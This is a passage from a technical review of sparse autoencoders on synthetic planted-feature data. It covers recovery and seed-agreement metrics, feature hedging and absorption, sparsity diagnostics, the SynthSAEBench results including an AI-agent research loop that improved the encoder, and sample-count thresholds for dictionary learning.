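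| Method and planted features | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| ReLU, 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| TopK, 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| TopK, 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Matching pursuit, 3,072 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| ConSDL, 3,072 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| ConSDL, 12,288 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

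Choi and colleagues' summary that SAE scores decline with both size and imbalance is right for the smaller dictionaries, but at the larger sizes TopK's score rises with imbalance. With 12,288 features, it goes from 0.18 to 0.36 as the imbalance grows. This fits the idea that each feature has its own threshold for being learned. Imbalance makes some features common enough to learn and the others even rarer. In a small dictionary, where every feature was already common enough, it can only lower the score.

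Imbalance also changes how the designs rank, with ReLU going from the best of the one-pass SAEs at β = 0 to the worst at β = 1. But its results at β = 1 are suspect because its explained variance is negative at all four sizes. An SAE that never activated a latent and always output the average sample would have zero explained variance and no sparsity penalty. The ReLU SAEs did worse than that, which suggests failed training more than a flaw in the loss.

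### Better codes for a finished dictionary

To separate the encoder's errors from the dictionary's, Choi and colleagues froze each trained decoder and recomputed the codes with 50 iterations of FISTA. The table gives the code correlation before and after this recomputation, for equally common features.

| Planted features | ReLU, own encoder | ReLU, FISTA | TopK, own encoder | TopK, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
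| 3,072 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 6,144 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 9,216 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 12,288 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

FISTA recovers most of what the encoder lost when the dictionary is good. For the ReLU SAE with 3,072 features, it also raises the explained variance from 0.66 to 0.89. It doesn't help when the dictionary is bad, which fits the encoder swap by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, whose SAE dictionaries were mostly poor.

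The amortisation gap that O'Neill and colleagues proved exists is therefore fairly large here, lowering code correlation by up to 0.18, but a bad dictionary lowers it much more. Choi and colleagues suspected that poor codes during training had also made the dictionaries worse. Because a test with a frozen decoder can't detect this, they removed the encoder from training.

### Sparse coding throughout training

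Their method is called Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL). Like older dictionary-learning algorithms, it alternates between codes and dictionary. For each batch of samples it does the following:

1. **Find the codes.** Starting from zero, FISTA finds a nonnegative code for each sample with the current dictionary and an L1 penalty. The synthetic experiments use 50 rounds.
2. **Refit the strengths.** To undo the shrinkage from the L1 penalty, ConSDL keeps the latents that FISTA chose, drops the penalty and adjusts their values with 5 to 30 gradient steps. This step can't activate a new latent.
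3. **Update the dictionary.** With the codes held fixed, ConSDL takes one gradient step on the decoder and rescales its columns to unit length. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a small penalty on similar latents that fire together.

Unlike L1, the similarity penalty discourages duplicate latents. For each active latent, ConSDL finds the most similar other latent active in the same sample. If their cosine similarity s exceeds a margin μ, it adds a penalty, which is (s − μ)² in the simplest version. The version in the code rises more steeply as s approaches 1. Two latents that point in similar directions but are never active in the same sample aren't penalized, which is sensible because both may be real features.

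ConSDL's decoder cosine was between 0.92 and 1.00 in all 16 settings, and its code correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00. The weakest results came from the largest dictionary at β = 1. ConSDL's codes were also too dense at β = 1, with 103 to 128 active latents where about 50 features were present. The generator aims for 60 features but falls short because no feature's firing rate can exceed 100%. Most of the extra latents must be only weakly active, because the correlations stayed high.

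This is strong evidence that a million samples are enough to learn these dictionaries, but weaker evidence about why the SAEs failed, because ConSDL differs from them in several ways. Choi and colleagues also chose its penalty and the number of refitting steps separately for each setting, using data whose true sparsity they knew.

An iterative encoder isn't enough on its own. The matching-pursuit SAE also computes each sample's code in many steps, yet it collapsed at 9,216 features, perhaps because, unlike FISTA, it can't revise a value once it's set. It's also unclear whether ConSDL would fail without its additions. The FISTA dictionary learning of Barin-Pacela and colleagues broke down at 5,000 features and above, but it had at most one sample per feature, whereas ConSDL had at least 81. Choi and colleagues tried to include that method but couldn't get stable results from it.

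They tested the parts separately only on real activations, where they could measure agreement between random starts but not recovery. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, FISTA alone left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead, and dictionaries from different starts had a mean matched cosine of 0.29. Refitting revived the dead latents and raised the agreement to 0.84, but about a quarter of the latents were near-duplicates. The similarity penalty removed the duplicates and lowered the agreement slightly, to 0.81.

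On CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, FISTA alone reached an agreement of 0.84, but three quarters of its latents were near-duplicates. With both additions, the agreement was 0.78 and almost no duplicates remained. So refitting was essential on one model but made little difference on the other. It would be easy to run the same comparison on planted dictionaries to see which step recovery depends on.

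The drawback is longer computing time. With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, training takes about 11 times as long per token as it does for a ReLU SAE, and computing codes afterwards takes nearly 60 times as long.

### Agreement between seeds as a substitute for the truth

On real models, researchers often compare SAEs trained from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. With planted data, researchers can test whether low agreement between seeds is a sign of poor recovery, because they can measure both.

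Across seven methods and 16 settings, Choi and colleagues found that seed agreement correlated with true recovery at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. Song and colleagues had found the same link on a tiny problem with 16 features in eight dimensions, where the agreement and recovery of TopK SAEs rose together during training and ended at about 0.97.

Recovery and agreement between runs are correlated across settings, and when features are equally common, agreement is close to the square of recovery. The ReLU SAE with 9,216 features has a recovery of 0.78 and an agreement of 0.62, and TopK with 6,144 has 0.81 and 0.67. If each run finds 78% of the features and the misses are random, two runs share about 61%. Agreement would also be about the square of recovery if every direction were somewhat wrong, with independent errors in each run, so we can't tell from the averages which happened.

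Agreement therefore understates recovery when runs make different mistakes, but it can overstate recovery when they make the same ones. In nine of the 16 settings, all with unequal frequencies, the matching-pursuit SAE had a recovery of at most 0.25 and an agreement of 0.50 to 0.64. Song and colleagues had described agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery, which does not hold in these settings. Agreement may be high here because every latent absorbed some of the same very common features, which would make any two latents look alike. Measuring the cosine between unmatched latents would test this.

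Code agreement reveals the problem, since it was never above 0.12 in those nine settings. But it can overstate how well the codes match the truth. For the ReLU SAE with 3,072 equally common features, codes from two seeds had a correlation of 0.97 with each other but only 0.83 with the truth. Both runs used the same kind of encoder and made the same errors on the same samples.

These exceptions affect how to interpret the results on real models. Averaged over two image models and two language models, ConSDL's seed agreement was 0.84 for dictionaries and 0.78 for codes, compared with 0.82 and 0.49 for the matching-pursuit SAE. Their dictionary agreement was nearly equal, even though the matching-pursuit SAE found almost nothing in most of the long-tailed planted data and ConSDL found nearly everything. The code agreement is better evidence for ConSDL. However, its latents were about as good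 as those of the best SAEs at picking out known categories of images and text, so the extra consistency had no clear benefit on that test.

Design choices can also raise agreement between runs without improving recovery. Near-duplicate latents raise agreement because a copy in one run is easy to match with a copy in another. When Choi and colleagues removed duplicates from the version of ConSDL without the similarity penalty, its agreement on CLIP fell from 0.85 to 0.78. Archetypal SAEs build every decoder column from a fixed set of reference points, usually averages of clusters in the data. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes their stability to their initialisation and to the design of the metric.

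Low agreement doesn't prove failure either. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) planted features that occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction. SAEs could recover the space each feature spans, but SAEs trained from different seeds divided it into different latents. A score that matches latents one by one counts this as disagreement. Surplus latents had a similar effect in Song and colleagues' experiments, where recovery was 0.95 but agreement only 0.77 with twice as many latents as planted features.

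Two latents that point the same way may still affect a model's output differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent's contribution from an image model's activations, did the same with its match from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. The second removal nearly reproduced the first for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE's width, and for no pairs when the SAEs had random decoders.

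Li's formula for the mismatch at the edited layer makes the reason plain. Relative to the size of the first contribution, the squared difference between the two is

1 + r² − 2rcq

where c is the decoder cosine, q is the cosine between the two latents' activities across the data, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li counts a pair as equivalent if this is at most 0.25. With equal strengths, the product cq then has to be at least 0.875. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.95 fails if its activities have a cosine of 0.9.

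## Autoencoders with the wrong width or the wrong sparsity

Nobody knows m or k for a language model, so researchers have to guess how many latents an SAE needs and how many should be active. Several experiments on planted dictionaries deliberately set one of these numbers wrong. If features are correlated, an SAE with too few latents, or too few active ones, learns blends of features, because the blends reconstruct the data better than the true directions. Having too many of either is usually less harmful.

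### One latent for two features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the smallest possible case, an SAE with one latent and data with two features. Suppose a parent feature and its child have perpendicular directions and strength 1. The parent fires alone in 30% of samples and together with its child in another 10%. The latent's decoder column w is a unit vector at an angle θ from the parent's direction towards the child's, and the SAE encodes each sample by measuring it along w. The squared error is sin²θ when the parent fires alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both fire, so the average loss is

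0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

At θ = 0, where w is exactly the parent's direction, the loss is 0.1, all of it from the missing child. Turning w slightly towards the child adds almost no loss when the parent fires alone, since sin²θ is tiny for small angles, but it recovers some of the child when both fire. The loss is lowest where tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1/0.3, at about 17 degrees, and is 30% lower there than at the correct direction. If the two frequencies were swapped, the best angle would be 40 degrees, close to an even blend.

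Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. They trained single-latent SAEs in 50 dimensions on data where the parent fired in a quarter of the samples and the child in a fifth of those. By the formula, the latent should contain 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent, and they found about a quarter as much in both the encoder and the decoder.

Recovery scores can easily miss this. At 17 degrees, the latent's cosine with the parent is 0.96, which passes Plascencia's strict threshold of 0.95. The latent still fires exactly when the parent does, so its F1 score as a detector would also be perfect.

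Hedging doesn't require a strict hierarchy. Suppose the latent fires with strength 1 exactly when feature 1 does, and the SAE also has a decoder offset. The best offset is then the average sample without feature 1, and the best decoder column is the difference between the average samples with and without it. If feature 2 fires with probability q₁ when feature 1 is active and q₀ when it isn't, the column is

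v₁ + (q₁ − q₀)v₂

The latent picks up a positive amount of features that tend to accompany its own and a negative amount of features that tend to be absent. The toy results have the signs that this formula predicts:

| Relation between the features | q₁ | q₀ | Amount of feature 2 in the latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | None | Not needed |
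| Feature 2 is a child of feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Positive | No |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | Positive | Yes |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | Negative | No |

A strong penalty helps with positive correlation because a latent that contains some of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 fires alone, and the penalty increases the loss for these extra firings. In the other two cases with mixing, the mixing causes no extra firings.

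When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it learned both correlated features perfectly, even with a weak penalty. This control is good evidence that the missing latent causes the mixing. The result for independent features also fits the 2022 maps, where narrow SAEs seem to have learned common features separately. The features in that data were almost independent, so blending them would have had little benefit.

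To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the components that the new latents now represent, so their decoder columns should shift along the new latents' directions. This shift appeared at every width tested on Gemma-2-2B, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and was far larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. In one example, a new latent represented CSS files (which set a web page's style), and the old latent that shifted most along its direction represented the HTML attribute used to link to such files.

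The measure subtracts only the shift expected along random directions. New latents probably lie where the data vary most, and old columns are also likely to drift there for reasons other than hedging. The decline with width is therefore better evidence of hedging than the small shift that remains at 65,536 latents.

### Which features a narrow SAE learns

Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 80 latents on 800 planted features, eight of them active at once. When the features were equally common, the decoder cosine was 0.75 and the agreement between random starts was 0.60.

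They then divided the 800 features into ten equal groups and drew each sample's features from a single group, with group frequencies following a Zipf law. The number of latents that matched a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a narrow SAE exaggerates the imbalance in its data. The most common group supplies 34% of the samples and, by this formula, gets about 38 of the 80 latents, which is fewer than half the number it needs. The rarest group supplies 3.4% of the samples and gets one or two latents.

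The same pattern appears on real activations. Song and colleagues compared TopK SAEs trained from different starts on Pythia-160M. Matched latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 among the rarest features and 0.96 among the most common.

### What surplus latents do

Matching the SAE's width to the number of true features is not enough for recovery. On Song and colleagues' 16-feature problem, TopK reached a decoder cosine of 0.97 at matched width, but a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty reached only 0.63. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.62 under the same one-to-one matching, so the ReLU SAE seems to have done no better than chance.

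With 160 latents for 80 features, agreement between runs (0.77) fell well below recovery (0.95). Song and colleagues attribute this gap to "selection ambiguity", meaning that several latents can match the same feature about equally well and different runs end up with different ones. The two scores also average over different sets of latents, since recovery counts only the 80 matched to planted features and agreement counts all 160. If the matched latents agree at about 0.90 (the square of 0.95), the other 80 must average about 0.64, and most of the disagreement would come from these unmatched latents.

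The sparsity rule affects what a surplus latent learns. With an L1 penalty, it tends to die or, as in some of Plascencia's wide SAEs, to duplicate another latent. TopK limits how many latents can be active at once, so a duplicate wastes one of those places, while a single latent for a common combination of features frees one. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from Demian Till in which an SAE learns a "red triangle" latent although it already has latents for "red" and "triangle".

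When one feature is the child of another, this saving leads to feature absorption. A latent for "New York" can include the direction for "US city", so the general latent no longer has to fire on New York. Someone using the general latent to detect US cities would then find unexplained gaps. Widening an SAE makes absorption worse but reduces hedging.

In a Matryoshka SAE, by contrast, the first group of latents has to reconstruct the input alone. This discourages absorption, but it also makes the group a very narrow SAE, which hedges. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two effects by changing the weight of the inner groups in the loss. For one parent with three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 made the errors nearly cancel, and the learned dictionary was almost correct. When the children fired at different rates, no single weight worked for all three.

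### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still mix them if it can't use enough latents at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for two perpendicular features and an SAE that may use only one latent per sample. When both features fire, this SAE must reconstruct them with one latent, as if it had no other. The proof fixes one latent at the second feature and turns the other by an angle θ from the first feature towards the second. When the features fire with equal strength, the loss has the same form as in the hedging example, p₁ sin²θ + p₁₂(1 − sin 2θ), where p₁ is how often the first feature fires alone and p₁₂ is how often both fire. The slope at θ = 0 is −2p₁₂, so if the features ever fire together, turning the latent slightly away from the correct direction lowers the loss.

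Their larger experiment used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features active. BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents learned every feature when an average of 11 latents were active. With an average of five, every latent was a mixture of features. With 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

The trained SAE with five active latents had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions and also limited to five. The true dictionary has to leave out more than half of the features present, while a blended latent can represent a feature along with those that usually occur with it. The comparison somewhat favors the trained SAE because it could learn an offset for the average of what it missed, and the true dictionary's offsets were fixed at zero. By a rough estimate, the learned offset explains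 well under half of the difference in error.

In another experiment, a bad starting point can't explain the result, because the researchers started the SAE at the true dictionary. The data had five features, two of them active on average, and they limited the SAE to an average of 1.8 active latents. Training moved the SAE away from the true dictionary, and its latents mixed in correlated features, positively where the correlation was positive and negatively where it was negative.

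Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents. When that number is too low, a wrong dictionary has lower reconstruction error than the true one, so choosing the SAE with the lower error means choosing the worse dictionary.

The theorem predicts that even independent features mix, since they sometimes fire together by chance, but in the experiment with five features, mixing disappeared when the correlation was zero. This is probably because the two use different sparsity limits. An SAE limited to one latent per sample drops the second feature exactly when the first is present, so what it misses depends on the first feature even if the two are independent. BatchTopK limits only the average number of active latents per sample and drops the weakest firings in a batch, whatever else is active in the sample. If this explanation is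 right, a limit that is too low should harm plain TopK more than BatchTopK. *Sparse but Wrong* includes no TopK experiments, but Song and colleagues found that too low a limit reduced TopK's recovery on planted data.

An SAE whose limit was lowered from 20 active latents to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one whose limit was raised from two to 11 kept many wrong ones. Mixed directions are good solutions while the limit is too low, and training apparently can't escape them once the limit is corrected. If k is uncertain, it is therefore safer to start too high.

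### Finding the right number of active latents

If two latents have both absorbed some of the same third feature, they overlap. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes using this as a diagnostic. The researcher trains SAEs with different numbers of active latents and computes, for each one,

c = the average, over all pairs of latents i and j, of |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|

The best number of active latents should be the one with the lowest c. With 50 planted features, c was lowest at 11 active latents, the true value. The minimum stayed close to 11 when 50 features shared 40 dimensions, so the diagnostic works under at least mild superposition.

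A second sign was that the number of active latents in JumpReLU SAEs stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties, much as the losses in the 2022 maps were "sticky".

A narrow SAE needs fewer active latents than the data has active features. With 25 latents for the 50 features, c was lowest when about 7.6 latents were active, which is the mean number of active features among the 25 most common. The latents were also cleanest at this sparsity, although they still showed hedging.

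On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, c rose steeply as the number of active latents fell below about 200. SAEs near this bend also did best at sparse probing, a test of whether a few latents can detect a labelled concept. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse. For Gemma, though, c was almost flat over a wide range above the bend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the diagnostic mainly for ruling out numbers of active latents that are clearly too low.

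A low c also isn't evidence that an SAE has learned anything. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, random directions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.017, so an untrained decoder would have a very low c. The diagnostic is useful for comparing SAEs that have trained successfully, but not for detecting SAEs like those Korznikov and colleagues found, whose directions had barely moved from their random start.

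Agreement between autoencoders trained from different random starts is a separate check. Song and colleagues found that both this agreement and recovery of the true dictionary fell when TopK's limit on active features was too high or too low. An untrained decoder would fail this check because two sets of random directions don't agree.

### A benchmark with four features per latent

SynthSAEBench combines these difficulties at a larger scale. Its 16,384 features range in frequency from 0.05% to 40% of samples. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which every feature above the lowest level has four children, at most one of which can fire at a time. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. Weak random correlations link features across the whole dictionary.

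Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a width ratio of 0.25, because they expect SAEs on language models to be narrower than the true dictionary too. The 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 active in a typical sample, so the natural choice for the number of active latents is 25. This assumes, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also does, that a narrow SAE learns roughly the most common features.

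The scores that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso publish for 25 active latents are averages over five random starts:

| SAE | F1 | Decoder cosine | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

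The Matryoshka SAE has the best directions and detectors but nearly the worst reconstruction. The matching-pursuit SAE reconstructs best but has the worst detectors. Someone who chose by explained variance would pick the matching-pursuit SAE, which has half the F1 score of the Matryoshka SAE.

The number of active latents changes the comparison a little. With 20 instead of 25, BatchTopK and JumpReLU reach an F1 of 0.82, while their decoder cosines barely change. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this F1 to absorption, which reduces the number of active latents needed because a parent's latent doesn't fire on some of its children. In general, more active latents raise recall and lower precision. Matryoshka SAEs do worse at 20, apparently because more of their latents almost stop firing.

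Logistic-regression probes, each trained on the true labels for one of the 4,096 most common features, have an average F1 of 0.97. So a simple linear method can detect these features, and the crowding of directions alone doesn't explain the SAEs' low F1 scores. But the probes have a great advantage because they are trained on labels, while an SAE has to discover the features without them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the results as evidence that the bottleneck lies in SAE designs and their training, since the data really are sparse sums of directions. This is true of the benchmark as they define it, but some of the shortfall comes from the chosen width. In a later test, Chanin gave a 4,096-column decoder the true feature activities and trained it to reconstruct the data. Its decoder cosine was only about 0.87. Copying the planted directions would score 1, but the decoder can reach a lower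 reconstruction error by adding some of the 12,288 missing features to the columns of the features they occur with, as in the calculation with q₁ and q₀. About 0.13 of the Matryoshka SAE's shortfall of 0.21 would therefore remain even with a perfect encoder.

The ranking of the designs was stable when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the frequencies or the depth of the trees. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for most designs and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if latents mix correlated features. The main exception to the stable ranking was that the plain ReLU SAE had the best decoder cosine when they made the strength of each feature vary much more from sample to sample, and they don't know why.

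### Better reconstruction from accidental overlaps

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the data dimension from 1,536 down to 256 while keeping the number of features fixed, which makes the planted directions overlap more. Most SAEs reconstructed worse as the overlap grew. The matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed better, but its decoder cosine and F1 fell. They conclude that this SAE exploits superposition noise, the accidental overlaps between directions.

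Once a matching-pursuit SAE has picked the latents that belong to a sample, it keeps adding latents until it has used all its steps. In a small space with many latents, some latent always fits the remainder fairly well by chance. By a rough calculation, 25 steps with 4,096 random columns explain about 13% of a random vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions and about 60% in 256. A single-pass encoder with the same columns gains less from the smaller space, rising from 12% to about 45%.

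Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think this may explain why the simple encoder is hard to beat despite the amortisation gap. But more powerful encoding doesn't always lead to worse features. Choi and colleagues' own iterative method recovered all four of their dictionaries, and matching pursuit recovered the two smaller ones. Those SAEs had a latent for every feature, whereas on SynthSAEBench three quarters of the features have no latent, so correct latents always leave part of the input unexplained. Training a matching-pursuit SAE with 16,384 latents on the benchmark would show how much of the problem comes from the missing latents.

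### AI agents improve the encoder

An SAE takes about 20 minutes to train on SynthSAEBench, so the benchmark is convenient for automated research. For *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop where it proposed an idea, implemented it, ran the experiment and wrote a report. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, then to 0.97 after another day with occasional human suggestions, matching the supervised probes. The decoder cosine rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

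The most interesting change was to the encoder. Claude found a 2010 paper on LISTA, a neural network that imitates a classical iterative method for sparse coding, and adapted it to a BatchTopK SAE. The new encoder adds one correction to the usual pass:

1. Compute the usual hidden values h = E(x − c) + b and keep the largest, which gives a first code z.
2. Compute the part of the sample that this code doesn't explain, r = x − c − Wz.
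3. Pass r through the same encoder matrix, add 0.3 times the result to h, and select the largest values again.

The earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart shows why this can help. In that example, a single pass halves the values of two features that fire together with strength 1. The correction raises both values from 0.5 to 0.575. It leaves a feature that fires alone at 1, because the first code already reconstructs the whole sample. More rounds would bring the pair closer to 1.

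On the benchmark, however, using more than three rounds or learning the size of the correction raised explained variance but made the features worse. Matching pursuit shows the same pattern. A little extra inference seems to remove interference between features, but too much gives the SAE more ways to fit the remainder with the wrong latents.

The other changes affected training. The new SAE started with more active latents than its target and gradually reduced them, which fits the finding that it is safer to start too high. It was a Matryoshka SAE whose inner groups received gradients from their own loss and from the full reconstruction, but not from the groups in between. It also sorted its latents by how often they fired before dividing them into groups, and gave slightly more weight to badly reconstructed samples. Claude came up with the encoder and the reweighting without prompting.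 The other ideas came from Chanin or from options already in Chanin's code.

The new SAE has an F1 of 0.97 but a decoder cosine of only 0.84, which surprised Chanin, who had expected the narrow width to spoil the detectors too. The two scores are compatible because a latent can fire at the right times even if its decoder direction is mixed, as the hedging latent at 17 degrees does. If reconstruction training can reach a cosine of at most about 0.87 at this width, the new SAE has closed two thirds of the gap between 0.78 and that limit. Going further would probably require more latents or a different loss.

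In a comment on Chanin's post, Bart Bussmann reported an F1 of 0.989 from Claude agents working on the same benchmark. For each active latent, their method subtracts the contributions of all the other latents from the sample and measures how well the latent fits the remainder. It sets the latent to zero if the fit is too weak, which removes about a third of the active latents. The method runs on a trained SAE, so it improves the codes without changing the directions. It can beat the supervised probes because each probe is a single linear measurement that doesn't first subtract what the other latents explain.

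These gains are too large to come from lucky random starts, since F1 varied by only about 0.002 between starts in the original benchmark. Overfitting to the benchmark is a more serious concern, because every experiment used the same planted dictionary and settings, and Chanin suspects that Claude tuned the design too closely to them. On language models, the encoder seems to break with a correction of 0.3, and with smaller corrections Chanin couldn't distinguish any improvement from noise.

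## The experiments measured against the predicted thresholds

Most SAEs that failed to recover a planted dictionary had more than enough data. Plascencia trained on about 900 times as many samples as the counting bound requires, and Choi and colleagues trained on 75 to 300 times the bound. The clear exception is the upper end of the size sweep by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, which had too few samples to determine the dictionary. In the other experiments, most of the shortfall in recovery comes from the SAEs and their training.

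### One table for all the experiments

Theory gives three thresholds that depend only on d, m and k:

- No learner can recover the dictionary exactly from fewer than 1/(1 − k/d) samples per feature.
- AMP needs more than m/d samples per feature to get started, and often more than that to finish.
- With a known dictionary, the L1 method can decode the samples if α is above about 2ρ ln(1/ρ). This rule is somewhat too strict at the densities in these experiments.

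The last column gives the best result among SAEs with a one-pass encoder. Scores are decoder cosines unless the table gives another measure.

| Data | α | α by the L1 rule | ρ | P/m | Counting bound | AMP minimum | M/m | Best SAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.010 | about 250 or more | 1.02 | 2 | 1 to 8 | almost complete |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, sample sweep | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 1 to 1,000 | 1.27 | 2.1 | 1 | code correlation 0.45 |
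| Size sweep, m = 500 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.020 | 10 | 1.14 | 6.3 | 1 | code correlation at most 0.5 |
| Size sweep, m = 1,000 | 0.093 | 0.092 | 0.010 | 5 | 1.12 | 11 | 1 | code correlation at most 0.5 |
| Size sweep, m = 5,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 1 | 1.09 | 40 | 1 | about chance |
| Size sweep, m = 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 72 | 1 | code correlation at most 0.5 |
| Plascencia, no nesting | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.031 | 1,024 | 1.14 | 4 | 0.5 to 2 | 4.6% of features above 0.95 |
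| Choi and colleagues, m = 3,072 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.020 | 326 | 1.08 | 4 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Choi and colleagues, m = 6,144 | 0.125 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 163 | 1.08 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Choi and colleagues, m = 9,216 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.007 | 109 | 1.08 | 12 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Choi and colleagues, m = 12,288 | 0.063 | 0.052 | 0.005 | 81 | 1.08 | 16 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.006 | not reported | 1.25 | 32 | 1 | 99.9% of features above 0.8 |
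| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.002 | 12,207 | 1.05 | 21 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

These thresholds are poor predictors of whether an SAE will recover a dictionary. Choi and colleagues' largest dictionary satisfies all three conditions, but no SAE recovered it. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionary misses the L1 rule by a factor of two, but TopK recovered nearly all of it.

TopK recovers less of the dictionary as the margin over AMP's minimum shrinks. In the data of Choi and colleagues, the margin falls from 81 times the minimum for the smallest dictionary to 20, 9 and 5 times for the others, and TopK's cosine falls from 0.98 to 0.81, 0.23 and 0.18. In the dictionary test of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, with 100 features and 5,000 samples, the margin was 23 times and TopK reached 0.93. SAEs may therefore have their own threshold, at perhaps 10 to 20 times AMP's minimum. This is only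 a guess from a few points, and density and training time per feature change along with the margin. A badly set penalty can also spoil recovery at any margin, as it probably did for Plascencia.

### Too few samples for any learner

In the experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues with 5,000 features in 125 dimensions, the 5,000 samples contain 625,000 numbers. The dictionary alone has 625,000 unknown entries, and the samples add 50,000 unknown activities. Fixing the length of every direction removes only 5,000 unknowns, so even if we knew which features were active in every sample, a continuum of dictionaries would fit the data equally well. With 10,000 features, there are about twice as many unknowns as known numbers.

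This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact dimensions, which the preprint doesn't state clearly. If α had stayed at 0.47, the counting bound would still be slightly above one sample per feature. One of these two dictionaries had one sample per feature, and the other had half a sample per feature.

The oracle proves only that someone who already has the dictionary can decode the samples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that it proves the problem is solvable at every scale they tested, but even a perfect algorithm would have failed to learn their two largest dictionaries. The results for those two are therefore no evidence that dictionary learning fails to scale.

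The dictionary with 1,000 features, by contrast, had five samples per feature, well above the counting bound of 1.12 but below AMP's minimum of 11. If the theory holds for this data, that dictionary is in the hard region, where the samples determine the dictionary but AMP can't find it. With 5,000 samples, this region begins at about 650 features.

FISTA dictionary learning began to fail near the predicted threshold, but the preprint is inconsistent about where, reporting success with up to 500 features in its results section and up to 1,000 in its conclusion. If the method did learn 1,000 features, it did so with less than half of AMP's minimum, and the m/d rule is wrong for this data or this algorithm. The decoder cosine at 1,000 features would be better evidence than the preprint's comparison with a linear probe, which concerns a single label.

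To test efficient learners on the two largest dictionaries, the sweep would need at least 200,000 and 720,000 samples in place of 5,000.

In the sweep over sample count, only the smallest run, with 100 samples, falls below the counting bound of 127. FISTA dictionary learning had a code correlation of about 0.5 in that run, although in theory nothing can be learned below the bound. But a random dictionary gave 0.30 in the test of starting points, so much of that 0.5 may be chance. The correlation rose to 0.98 between 100 and 1,000 samples, a range too wide to distinguish the counting bound from AMP's threshold.

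### Enough samples, wrong dictionary

The strongest evidence against the SAEs comes from the data of Choi and colleagues. Their own method recovered all four dictionaries from a million samples, so the samples contained enough information, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the replica method.

Plascencia's SAEs very probably had enough information to recover the dictionary, though the argument for this is indirect. The counting bound is 293 samples, AMP's minimum is 1,024, and the SAEs had 262,144. No other learner has worked on exactly this data, but the smallest dictionary of Choi and colleagues has the same α and a somewhat lower density, and ReLU SAEs recovered it from a third as many samples per feature.

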